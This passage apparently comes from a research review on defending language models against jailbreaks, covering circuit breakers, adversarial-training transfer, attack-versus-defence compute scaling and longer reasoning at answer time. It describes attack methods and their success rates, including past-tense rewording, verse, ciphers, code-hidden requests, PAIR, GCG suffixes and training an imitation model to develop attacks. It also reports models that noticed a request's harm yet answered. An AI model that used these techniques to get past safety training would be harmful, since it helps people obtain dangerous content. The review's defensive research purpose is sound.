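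LAT also works on activations, but the developer searches for a perturbation that causes harmful output and trains the model to refuse despite it. Circuit breakers require the developer to cover the kinds of harmful output that matter, without a search or a simulated attacker. Zou and colleagues consider this a much better-defined task than covering every possible input.

Circuit breakers did well in their first tests, which covered ten conditions, including plain requests, hand-written jailbreaks, other languages, PAIR, a version of TAP, GCG and direct manipulation of the model's internals. On Mistral 7B, the average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, compared with 31.7% for R2D2, and the model kept almost all of its conversational ability. R2D2 remained slightly better against GCG, the attack it had trained on. The most successful attack on the circuit-breaker model was PAIR,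 at 23.3%, which needs only black-box access. On Llama 3 8B, the average fell from 38.1% to 3.8%.

Comparing success rates between papers needs some care. Zou and colleagues found that PAIR broke R2D2 on 59.9% of requests, while *MIXAT* reports 7.5% for the same attack and defence. PAIR's success rate depends on which model writes the prompts and how many tries it gets, so it partly reflects the testers' effort.

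Circuit breakers have also done less well in tests by other researchers. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, Liu and colleagues found that they reduced the success rate of one set of jailbreaks only from 30.3% to 29.7%. Within weeks of the original paper, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a 100% success rate by perturbing a circuit-breaker model's embeddings, although that attack requires white-box access.

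## Does training on some attacks protect against different ones?

The value of adversarial training depends largely on transfer, meaning protection against attacks the model has not seen. Transfer varies a lot between the methods described so far. R2D2 resisted the optimised suffixes it trained on much better than other attacks, while MixAT also resisted several attacks that were missing from its training. The difference presumably depends on whether the model learned to recognise a harmful request in any disguise or only in particular disguises, which would not protect it against new ones.

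### The case for transfer

Someone who wants instructions for making a nerve agent can put the same request in a short story, a fake safety audit or a string of odd characters. In each case, the model has to identify the request before it can give a useful answer. If training teaches the model to refuse at that point, training on short-story jailbreaks should also help against fake audits.

Attackers also reuse each other's ideas. In their survey, Xu and colleagues observe that most jailbreaks still depend on strategies designed by people, and that the resulting prompts often recycle fixed patterns. *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a paper from 2025, turned this observation into a hypothesis: new jailbreaks are mostly recombinations of skills from old ones. It drew on 32 papers about attacks, published over two years, and used an automated pipeline to extract the skills in each attack. It then compressed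 them with sparse dictionary learning. In this technique, a program represents each skill as a list of numbers $v$ and looks for a dictionary $D$ of basic elements such that

$$v \approx D\alpha, \qquad \text{with most entries of } \alpha \text{ equal to zero}$$

Each skill then becomes a mixture of a few dictionary entries, and a language model writes a readable description of each entry. Dictionaries built from earlier attacks could describe later ones well, and the descriptions improved as the dictionary covered more skills. The training method based on this result combines several entries into new attacks and trains the model on those instead of the original attacks. It made models more robust to unseen attacks and kept over-refusal low.

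A weakness of the argument from the dictionary alone is that almost any attack looks familiar in hindsight if the description is general enough. For example, "sets the request in a fictional world" fits thousands of prompts that a model might treat very differently. The training results are better evidence because they measure what the model does.

Recombining known tactics can also help the attacker. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) attacked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b with familiar tactics. A single tactic worked in one of seven categories of harm. Adding a second raised this to five, and a third made no further difference. The test was small, with ten prompts per category, and Shida and colleagues work for a security company. They conclude that there are too many combinations for developers to cover in training. *Adversarial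 Déjà Vu* proposes that developers don't need to cover them all, because a model trained on enough combinations will handle the rest. Much of the disagreement about transfer is over whether this holds for attacks that somebody has chosen because they work.

### Mismatched generalization

The best-known argument against transfer comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which predates most of the methods in this field and proposes two reasons why safety training fails. One, called competing objectives, is that developers train a model to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to be safe. An attacker can therefore write instructions that the model would have to disobey to refuse.

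The other reason, mismatched generalization, bears directly on transfer. A model learns its abilities from a huge and varied body of text, but its safety training uses a much smaller and narrower set of examples, which leaves many of those abilities uncovered. If an attacker makes a request through one of them, the model understands it and answers instead of refusing. Their clearest example was Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Large models had learned Base64 from their general training but had probably never been trained to refuse a request written in it.

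Wei and colleagues used the two ideas to design new attacks and tested them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023. They started with 32 harmful requests based on the developers' safety testing, and the new attacks succeeded on all of them. They then ran the best attacks on 317 more requests that they had not seen while designing them. Across all the requests, the success rate was over 96%. The models are long out of date, and the researchers counted any relevant answer as a success without checking its quality.

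The argument remains more relevant than the numbers. It implies that each new ability can open a gap, so a larger model may be harder to protect unless its safety training grows with it. Wei and colleagues called for "safety-capability parity", in which the safety mechanism is as sophisticated as the model it protects. For example, a filter too simple to read a code will miss requests written in that code.

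### The past-tense gap

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that refusals often did not carry over even between ordinary English sentences, with no exotic input such as Base64. They took 100 harmful requests and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each one into a question about how people did the same thing in the past. An attack counted as successful if any of 20 rewordings of a request produced a harmful answer.

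| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

These rates depend a good deal on the judge. They were measured with GPT-4 as the judge. With Llama 3 70B instead, the past-tense rate was 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the attack needs no skill, no special access and hardly any money, and a single past-tense rewording worked on 57% of requests to GPT-4o.

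R2D2 is the most relevant model here because it was adversarially trained on GCG suffixes. It did worst of the eight models in the study, which suggests that resistance to strange strings of tokens helped little against a simple change of tense. However, the study did not test the same model without adversarial training, so it is unclear whether that training helped slightly or not at all. R2D2 also complied with far more direct requests than the commercial models did, so its refusals were weak even without the change of tense.

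Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal training includes few past-tense requests, and that models may represent these too differently from other requests for refusals to carry over. Future-tense requests may succeed less often because models treat questions about history as less harmful than questions about plans. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons before answering, often noted that a past-tense request might be harmful, then answered because it was about history. Its answers tended to be less useful to an attacker, although the GPT-4 judge counted 78% of the attacks as successful.

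### Do newer models have the same gaps?

The past-tense gap was public knowledge by July 2024, so developers have had plenty of time to train against it, but models from 2025 still had it. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tried eight older jailbreaks on 11 models, sending each of 100 harmful requests once per jailbreak. The past tense worked on 61% of requests to OpenAI's o3 and 62% to o4-mini, while each of the other seven jailbreaks worked on no more than 8% for either model.

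GPT-5, released in August 2025, had improved only partly. Putting requests in the past tense succeeded on 45% of them, compared with 61% for GPT-4o in the same test. A well-known cipher attack succeeded on 3%, but hiding the request in computer code succeeded on 51%. Xu, Ying and colleagues used a lenient judge that counted any information someone could plausibly misuse as a success, so some of these answers may be closer to historical description than to instructions. GPT-5 is the newest OpenAI model they tested, and OpenAI has since trained several generations of models on attacks from GPT-Red.

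They also had each model screen the requests before answering them. On average, the models let through 75% of the past-tense requests but only 2% of those hidden in code. In one case, GPT-5 rated a past-tense question about extortion as definitely harmless, citing its academic tone. The models seem to have detected the signs of an attack more reliably than the harm in the request, which would explain why attacks that resemble ordinary questions get through. Redwood Research had the same worry about its injury classifier.

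Other changes of style have revealed similar gaps in protection. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, put harmful requests into verse and sent them to 25 models. Poems written by hand succeeded 62% of the time on average, and automatic conversions about 43%, well above the rates for the same kind of request in prose. Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *PAST2HARM*, found that the past-tense attack also worked on all three image generators tested, including models from Google and OpenAI. The exact rates are uncertain because the abstract gives 67% to 100%, while the results section gives an average of about 62%.

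### Gaps in training or flaws in the computation?

The best remedy for such gaps depends on their cause. In *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, the AI safety researcher Jacob Pfau proposes dividing attacks by what they exploit. Generalization attacks exploit situations where training left the right behavior unspecified. For instance, training on ordinary questions and answers doesn't settle what a model should do when a user says that someone will kill them unless they build a bomb. Cognition attacks exploit the model's computation. A capable model has many useful internal mechanisms, and an unusual input can make them interact in a way that causes the model to fail badly. Pfau's examples include GCG suffixes and text in Base64.

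Pfau expects more and better training data to reduce generalization attacks steadily but is less sure about its effect on cognition attacks. Rewording or filtering an input before it reaches the model should stop many cognition attacks, because a suffix that depends on exact tokens rarely works after paraphrasing. This would do little against generalization attacks, such as a story about a death threat, which still works when reworded. If Pfau is right, results for one kind of attack are a poor guide to the other. The role play and persuasion that medium-effort attackers use are mostly generalization attacks, which more training should help with.

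The distinction is harder to apply to particular attacks. Pfau classes Base64 as a cognition attack, whereas Wei and colleagues used it as their main example of a gap in safety training. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) offer evidence in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that many jailbreaks involve both. They tested 10,329 attack prompts, made from 33 strategies and 313 harmful requests, on 20 open models and measured how similarly the models represented harmless prompts. An attack's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models' representations were more similar.

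They then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. The imitator saw none of the other model's responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks, yet attacks developed on it became more effective against the model it had copied. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks are due to a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not merely to safety training that fails to generalise. The two explanations are compatible. A model probably extends its refusals to inputs that it represents much like its training examples, so its representations determine which inputs missing from training it fails to refuse. The experiment also shows how an attacker with only black-box access to a commercial model could train an open model to imitate it and develop attacks on the imitator.

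### Holding out a whole family

To measure transfer, researchers need to test a model on kinds of attack that were not in its training data. The easiest split, which sets aside a random fifth of all the prompts for testing, leaves every kind in the training data. If there are 1,000 prompts of each of six kinds, about 800 of each will end up in training, and the test will contain only new prompts of those same six kinds.

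Random splits can also leak in less obvious ways. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, found that the prompts in a published collection of suffix attacks all shared one underlying request and differed mainly in their suffixes. A detector trained on some of them could catch the others by recognising the request, without learning anything about suffixes. The study therefore built a replacement set with 850 different requests.

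A leave-one-family-out test is stricter:

1. Sort the attacks into families according to how they work.
2. Remove every example of one family from the data, including the examples used to choose settings during development.
3. Train the defence on the remaining families and on harmless prompts.
4. Test it on the missing family, using harmful requests that did not appear in training, and on new harmless prompts.
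5. Repeat the process with each family left out in turn, and report the worst result as well as the average.

The second step is easy to get wrong. If a developer tries 20 versions of a defence and keeps the one that does best on the "unseen" attack family, they have in effect trained on that family.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a careful version of this test, but for attacks that get a model to reveal its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) rather than for jailbreaks. It left each of four attack families out of both training and validation, and the detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the missing families, with no false alarms. The result may be partly due to the task, because prompts that all aim to extract hidden instructions have more in common than jailbreaks for weapons, fraud and malware do.

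How strict the test is depends on how researchers divide attacks into families. If they count two programs that produce nearly identical suffixes as separate families, leaving one out of training makes the test only slightly harder. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that develops AI tests, deals with this by classifying attacks according to the mechanism that gets past the safeguards, with rules that assign each attack to a single category. It includes at least one type of attack from each of eight categories. MLCommons keeps the specific attacks secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test.

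### AttentionSwitch and the limits of a fixed test

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) reports one of the most encouraging results for transfer. Its method defends a model without changing the model's weights. It selects a fifth of the attention heads, the components that determine which parts of a text influence each other, and learns when to strengthen or weaken each head's output. Training takes only 30 examples, 15 harmful requests paired with refusals and 15 harmless ones paired with the model's normal answers.

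Obidov and colleagues tested the method on five open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, varying which harmful examples the models trained on. They measured the attack rejection rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses, over nine types of attack with 235 prompts each. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Harmful examples in training | Attacks rejected | Ordinary requests answered | Harmless look-alikes refused |
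|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 71.21% | 99.08% | 8.64% |
| Plain harmful requests | 96.44% | 98.52% | 10.32% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 98.32% | 97.00% | 11.12% |
| GCG suffixes | 97.18% | 97.96% | 11.44% |
| A mixture of all three | 96.58% | 97.68% | 10.08% |

Training on plain requests worked about as well as training on the mixture, although the plain requests contained no jailbreaks. The models evidently learned something about harmful requests that still applied when an attacker disguised them. For example, training on plain requests raised the average rejection rate for prompts from PAIR, the attack in the set most like what a medium-effort attacker would use, from 49% to 94%.

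The result for the mixture is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems. Six of the nine attacks were not in the mixture, but five of those six use gradients to search for tokens, as does GCG, which was in it. Only the sixth, PAIR, belongs to a clearly different family.

A model can also reject most attacks by refusing nearly everything. After standard fine-tuning on the same mixture of 30 examples, models rejected 96.14% of attacks, almost as many as with AttentionSwitch, but they answered fewer than a quarter of ordinary requests, a problem AttentionSwitch avoided.

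These figures don't show that the defended models are robust, because the test prompts were fixed. At a rejection rate of 96.44%, about 75 of the 2,115 prompts still work on a typical model. An attacker would look for more prompts like those and ignore the rest. Protection that transfers to a fixed set of attacks may therefore disappear when someone searches for attacks the defence misses.

Obidov and colleagues ran such a search against models trained only on plain requests. When PAIR could revise its prompts using the defended model's own replies, the average rejection rate fell from 94% to 82%, so about three times as many attacks succeeded. Searching for GCG suffixes directly against the defended models lowered the average from 96% to 89%, and the rate for DeepSeek 7B from 93% to 71%. The defended models still rejected more attacks than the original models did, and more on average than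 the two rival defences in the same test. But their rejection rates were well below those measured with fixed prompts, and PAIR is a public tool that anyone with an ordinary account can run.

The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of defences. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared several safeguards using two automated attacks. A genetic search, which repeatedly alters and recombines prompts, got past a guard model in only 3% of attempts, which made the guard look like the safeguard worth keeping. An attack driven by a language model got past the same guard in about 19%, although it typically made 24 tries per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search. Against a safeguard that reminded the target model to refuse, the genetic search succeeded 75% of the time and the language-model attack 7%.

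### Where protection carries over, and where it doesn't

Protection transfers most reliably between different requests that use the same tactic. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on 50 other requests. When rewordings made up 5% of the training data, the past-tense attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, but the model also refused 22% of borderline but harmless requests, up from 3%. When they made up 2%, the attack still worked on 24% of requests, but the model refused only 6% of the borderline ones. A developer who knows about a tactic can thus block it with a few hundred examples, though the model will refuse more harmless requests. This is the principle behind rapid response, in which a developer generates variants of a newly discovered attack and trains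 on them straight away.

The results for MixAT and for AttentionSwitch's plain-request training are fairly good evidence that protection also transfers to new wording if it stays close in style to the training examples. The past-tense and poetry attacks show that even a small change in style can weaken this protection.

Evidence is mixed on whether safety training in English carries over to other languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite two studies in which it did, possibly because models represent the same idea similarly across languages. But they also list languages with little text online among the known weak points of refusal training. An attacker with a translation tool can try dozens of languages in an afternoon, so good results in French and Spanish provide little assurance.

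Protection against encoded requests tends to cover the codes that developers have already seen. The cipher attack that Xu, Ying and colleagues tried almost never worked on GPT-5, o3 or o4-mini, but it succeeded on 76% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, also from 2025, and 89% of requests to DeepSeek-v3. Protection tends to be weaker against new codes, as mismatched generalization would predict. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) found that some models from 2025 and 2026 answered harmful requests in unfamiliar encodings that older models were not capable enough to use.

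Long conversations make some models easier to attack, but not others. *Automating Deception* (2025) compared the same attacks with and without the earlier turns of a conversation. The earlier turns raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points on average for GPT-4o, but made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused nearly everything either way. The effect also depended on the request. For example, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini were less likely to produce offensive content when given the earlier turns.

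Training on single messages seems to help only a little against multi-turn attacks. Liu and colleagues' self-play method, which trains on one exchange at a time, halved the success rate of single-message jailbreaks on their largest model but did much less against the multi-turn attack X-Teaming. *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, however, found that training on combined skills also improved resistance to multi-turn attacks. That may be because many multi-turn attacks use the same tactics as single-message ones, spread over more turns.

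## How many attacks are enough, and what does more training cost?

Suppose a developer has trained a model until it refuses 98% of the tactics that an attacker might use. If each tactic works or fails independently of the rest, someone who tries $n$ different tactics on a request finds at least one that works with probability

$$P = 1 - 0.98^{n}$$

For 50 tactics, which a patient person could try in a day or two, $P$ is about 64%. If the developer blocks 99% of tactics instead, $P$ is still just under 40%. Getting $P$ below 5% requires blocking 99.9%, which means closing 19 of every 20 gaps that the earlier training left open.

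Tactics rarely fail independently, though. A model that refuses a request presented as academic research will usually refuse the same request presented as journalism. If the 50 tactics are really ten ideas with five wordings each, and the wordings of each idea work or fail together, the attacker has only ten independent tries and succeeds about 18% of the time. If all 50 depend on the same weakness, the chance of success is 2%. For a given average success rate, correlation therefore makes the attacker less likely to succeed at all. But it makes each success more useful, because the other four wordings of that idea probably work too, and will keep working if the developer patches only the first.

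Failures can also cluster by request. For example, a model might block every tactic for 90% of harmful requests but fail against a fifth of tactics for each of the other 10%. It would still block 98% of attempts on average. Someone who tried 50 tactics would almost certainly get an answer to any request in the vulnerable 10%, but never to the rest. Whether that is acceptable depends on which requests are vulnerable.

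The 98% is an average over tactics that the developer thought to test. Attackers can start with whatever looks least familiar and learn from each refusal, so their odds per tactic may be much better than 2%, even without resending the same prompt in the hope of a different answer. More training attacks therefore help mainly if they contain new ideas, because new wordings of an idea that the model already refuses don't lower $P$.

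### Compute for attack and defence

A defence with gaps can still be good enough if finding a gap takes more resources than the attacker has. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) measured how the resources an attacker needs change as a developer puts more into adversarial training. It used two families of open models, Pythia (built for research, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion).

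Six of the seven tasks Howe and colleagues used asked a model to sort text into two categories. An attack on these tasks succeeds if it turns a correct answer into a wrong one, so no judge is needed. Two of the tasks were telling spam from ordinary email and positive film reviews from negative ones. Another two were picking the more helpful or the more harmless of two chatbot conversations. The two simplest were checking whether two passwords matched and which of two words was longer. The seventh task, which they ran only on Qwen2.5 chat models without further training, used StrongREJECT, a set of harmful questions that a model should refuse.

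All three attacks added a short string of tokens, usually at the end of the text. GCG searched for a string of ten tokens, BEAST built a 25-token string one token at a time without using gradients, and a baseline called RandomToken repeatedly tried random strings of ten tokens. In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. They strengthened the attacks from round to round because otherwise the attacks would soon have stopped working.

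Without adversarial training, size was an unreliable protection. GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model on nearly all film reviews and the largest on fewer than 20%. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. The benefit of extra attack compute was much more regular. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the compute spent on the attack, the results roughly followed

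$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model, task and attack. When $\rho$ is small, this is close to a power law, $\rho \approx 10^{b}\kappa^{a}$. An attacker who spends more can expect to do better by a predictable amount, with no sudden point at which the defence becomes impossible to break.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training, or about 1,000 attacked examples, cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round took so much more compute on a large model that smaller models reached the same level with less compute overall.

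To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues estimated how much compute $A$ an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate after the developer has spent $D$ on adversarial training. With both quantities on logarithmic scales, the results lie near straight lines, which means that

$$A \propto D^{s}$$

where $s$ is the slope of the line. At a slope of 1, doubling the defence budget would double the cost of an attack. On the spam task, the slope was below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a developer who spends 100 times as much on training makes the attack only 10 times as expensive, and one who spends 10,000 times as much makes it 100 times as expensive.

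Gleave (2024), one of the paper's co-authors, was more optimistic in an earlier talk on the project, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*. Gleave described the compute needed for an attack as proportional to the compute used for defence, so a developer could double the first by doubling the second, but warned that defence took orders of magnitude more compute than attack.

The comparison makes the defender's position look worse than it is in practice, because $D$ covers the whole training run while $A$ covers an attack on a single input. A developer trains once and is protected against everyone, but an attacker who searches from scratch has to pay again for each request. The developer loses that advantage if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Developers can also spend far more than a person with a few thousand dollars, as OpenAI's work on GPT-Red shows.

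For an attacker on a fixed budget, the absolute cost of an attack matters more than the slope. An increase from $10 to $100 hardly inconveniences a medium-effort attacker, but an increase from $1,000 to $10,000 makes the attack unaffordable. Even with a slope below 1, a defender can still make attacks too expensive for this attacker.

### Could defence win in the long run?

Howe and colleagues think that attacking a sufficiently large model might eventually cost more than defending it, even if the slope of attack cost against defence cost stays below 1 for each individual model. In their results, an attack costs more on larger models for the same spending on defence. Their conclusion depends on this trend continuing and on developers increasing both model size and adversarial training.

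Howe and colleagues' experiments on unfamiliar attacks give some support to the idea that size helps. Models of all sizes trained on GCG suffixes also resisted BEAST. When GCG put its tokens nine-tenths of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. But when the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Training on the weak RandomToken attack also gave large models less protection against GCG than it gave small ones. They suspect that small models relied on crude signs of an attack, and that even training on random tokens could correct this.

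The long-run argument is an extrapolation from models far smaller than today's commercial ones, and from tasks in which an attacker only has to change one label. A jailbreaker needs a chatbot to write something long, accurate and useful, which may be harder. But a jailbreaker can also write any prompt, while the attacks in these tests could only insert 10 or 25 tokens. Howe and colleagues found that the slope became even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training, as it usually would in practice.

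Compute is also a poor measure of the effort a person puts into role play or persuasion. Gleave expected that enough adversarial training would eliminate optimised suffixes, but thought that socially engineering a model might get easier as models become more capable and pick up more misleading patterns from their data. The classification results are more directly relevant to the filters that companies place around a chatbot, because those filters are also classifiers. Howe and colleagues add that training methods that need less compute, such as perturbing a model's activations, could shift the balance towards the defender.

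### Does robustness need more data?

Research on image classifiers offers one theoretical reason developers may need so many examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares the number of examples a classifier needs for ordinary accuracy with the number it needs for accuracy under attack.

In their main model, each example is a list of $d$ numbers drawn from one of two overlapping bell-shaped clouds, and the classifier has to say which. They set the overlap so that a single labelled example is enough to classify new points with at most 1% error. Then they let an attacker change each of the $d$ numbers by up to $\varepsilon$. The number of examples $n$ needed to withstand this satisfies

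$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^{2}\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the requirement grows roughly with $\sqrt{d}$. If $d$ is 10,000, $\sqrt{d}$ is 100, although the constants and the logarithm make the real ratio uncertain.

The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm, so a better training method cannot avoid it. It also applies when the attacker knows nothing about the classifier, because the proof uses only one fixed change for each class. In this model, restricting the attacker to black-box access would therefore not remove the need for more data.

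Their experiments showed the same gap. Under attack, a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 classified its training pictures correctly but only 47% of new pictures. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of new pictures correctly. The 300 million synthetic images that Bartoldson and colleagues later used are one response to this gap.

Robustness does not always require more data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied data in which every feature is either −1 or +1. A simple linear classifier again needed many more examples to be robust, but one that first rounded each feature to the nearer of the two values needed no more than usual, because the rounding erased the attacker's small changes. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of this research, also describes work in which the number of examples needed depended on how the data were distributed.

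None of these results gives the amount of training data a model needs to resist jailbreaks, because the proofs concern small changes to fixed lists of features, while a jailbreaker can replace the whole prompt. Still, the results make it unwise to assume that the amount of data needed to teach a model to refuse ordinary harmful requests is enough to teach it to refuse disguised ones.

### Training on short suffixes

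Longer suffixes tend to be stronger, but generating them for training takes more memory and time. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied how long the training suffixes need to be. Their result is more encouraging, because training on short suffixes helps models defend against longer ones.

They worked out the theory for a simplified transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, which had to solve regression problems from examples in its prompt. The attacker adds corrupted examples, which stand in for the tokens of a suffix. If $M_{train}$ is the number of corrupted examples during training, $M_{test}$ the number in a later attack and $N$ the number of clean examples, the upper limit on the model's error contains a term proportional to

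$$N^{2}\,\frac{M_{test}^{2}}{M_{train}^{4}} = N^{2}\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{test}}}{M_{train}}\right)^{4}$$

This term stays the same if $M_{train}$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{M_{test}}$. To keep the same guarantee against suffixes four times as long, a developer only has to double the length of the training suffixes.

Fu and colleagues found broadly consistent results on five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked it with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. On all five models, GCG's success rate rose and fell with $\sqrt{M_{test}}/M_{train}$, where $M_{test}$ and $M_{train}$ are the suffix lengths in testing and training. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks of every tested length by at least 30%. This training took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

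The relation was much less consistent for other ways of generating suffixes. With BEAST, for instance, it appeared clearly on some models but not on Llama 3 8B. Two other attacks almost never worked after training, so their success rates varied too little to show much correlation.

Lengthening the training suffixes from 20 to 50 tokens did not help against PAIR. Without adversarial training, PAIR succeeded on 84% of requests to Vicuna 7B, an early open chat model. That rate fell to 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, but only to 55% after training on 50-token suffixes. On Qwen2.5 7B, it fell from 71% to 25% with the shorter suffixes and 26% with the longer ones. By contrast, the success rate of DeepInception, an attack that hides a request inside nested fictional scenes, dropped to zero on both models. Suffix training evidently made these models somewhat better at refusing in general.

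### How capable is the attacker?

The effort an attack takes also depends on the attacker. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target language models. The attackers were 22 open models, fine-tuned to remove their refusals. The 29 targets included commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

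Each attacker tried PAIR, TAP, PAP's persuasion strategies and Crescendo, which escalates over several turns, on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench. It had up to 25 tries per request. Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and defined the gap between attacker score $a$ and target score $t$ as

$$\delta = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

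More capable models were better attackers and, in most cases, harder targets. Success fell steeply once the target was more capable than the attacker. For a typical target, the fitted relation was

$$\log\frac{ASR}{1-ASR} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

By this formula, an attacker succeeds on about 31% of requests to an equally capable model. Panfilov and colleagues assigned a human attacker an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. That person would succeed on about 64% of requests to a model that scores 80%, but only 11% of requests to one that scores 95%. They conclude that human attackers will gradually become less effective.

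The forecast treats a person's skill as fixed and measurable by an exam. But people can recruit help, and when a trick works on one request, they try it on the next. The automated attacks did not reuse tricks this way. A medium-effort attacker can also download an open model and have it write the prompts, so each stronger open release makes that attacker more capable at no cost. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that companies retest their existing products whenever a stronger open model is released. They also acknowledge that training a model specifically to jailbreak others could make it a much better attacker than its exam scores suggest. OpenAI has since trained such a model, GPT-Red.

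Exam scores also predict defence imperfectly. Four early Llama models, three versions of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, were far more robust than their scores implied, even against much stronger attackers. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the models' safety training is responsible. Llama 2 was known for refusing too much, and Llama 3 8B seems to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend. This is some of the better evidence that deliberate training can add protection beyond what capability brings, and it fits Davies's view that dedicated engineering has made frontier models harder to attack. But nobody outside Meta knows exactly what the company did, and Llama 2's resistance may have come partly from its tendency to refuse.

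### More thinking at answer time

Developers can also use extra compute when a model answers, rather than during training. Models that reason in writing before they reply can work through a suspicious request for longer. Unlike adversarial training, this approach does not require developers to know the attacks in advance. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested it at OpenAI on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarially training them for the test tasks.

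More reasoning helped most where the right answer was clear. In one test, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore text that an attacker had written to make it give a particular wrong answer. At a fixed level of attacker effort, the attack success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests with instructions hidden in a web page. Longer reasoning also improved resistance to a set of 35 known jailbreaks.

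When another language model could freely rewrite harmful requests and learn from its failures, it usually succeeded within a few tries, however long the target reasoned. It often removed the harmful intent from the wording and asked for general information still relevant to the original request. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rules, since answering the rewritten request might not break OpenAI's policies. A medium-effort attacker can exploit this ambiguity, so the explanation may not be very reassuring.

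They also had 40 experienced testers attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The testers then tried successful prompts from each level at the other levels.

| Level of reasoning | Attacks from other levels that worked | Average attempts before a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
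| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest reasoning level doubled the number of attempts an attacker needed to 23, which is still well within medium effort. Attacks were also less likely to carry over to a model that reasoned for longer, though the rate was nearly the same at the top three levels.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on 12 open models, with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored hidden instructions about 35% of the time at the lowest limit and 75% at the highest. Raising the limit made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every limit.

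Wu and colleagues also found a drawback when the user can read the reasoning, as with open models and some commercial ones. If each token has at least a small chance $p$ of revealing something harmful, the chance that a chain of $L$ tokens reveals it somewhere is at least

$$1-(1-p)^{L}$$

The same calculation as for the 50 tactics, with $p$ at one in 10,000, gives a probability of about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues tested harmful requests and judged only the reasoning, the share of safe results fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as the reasoning got longer. Hiding the reasoning removes most of this risk, though they note that attackers can sometimes trick a model into revealing it.

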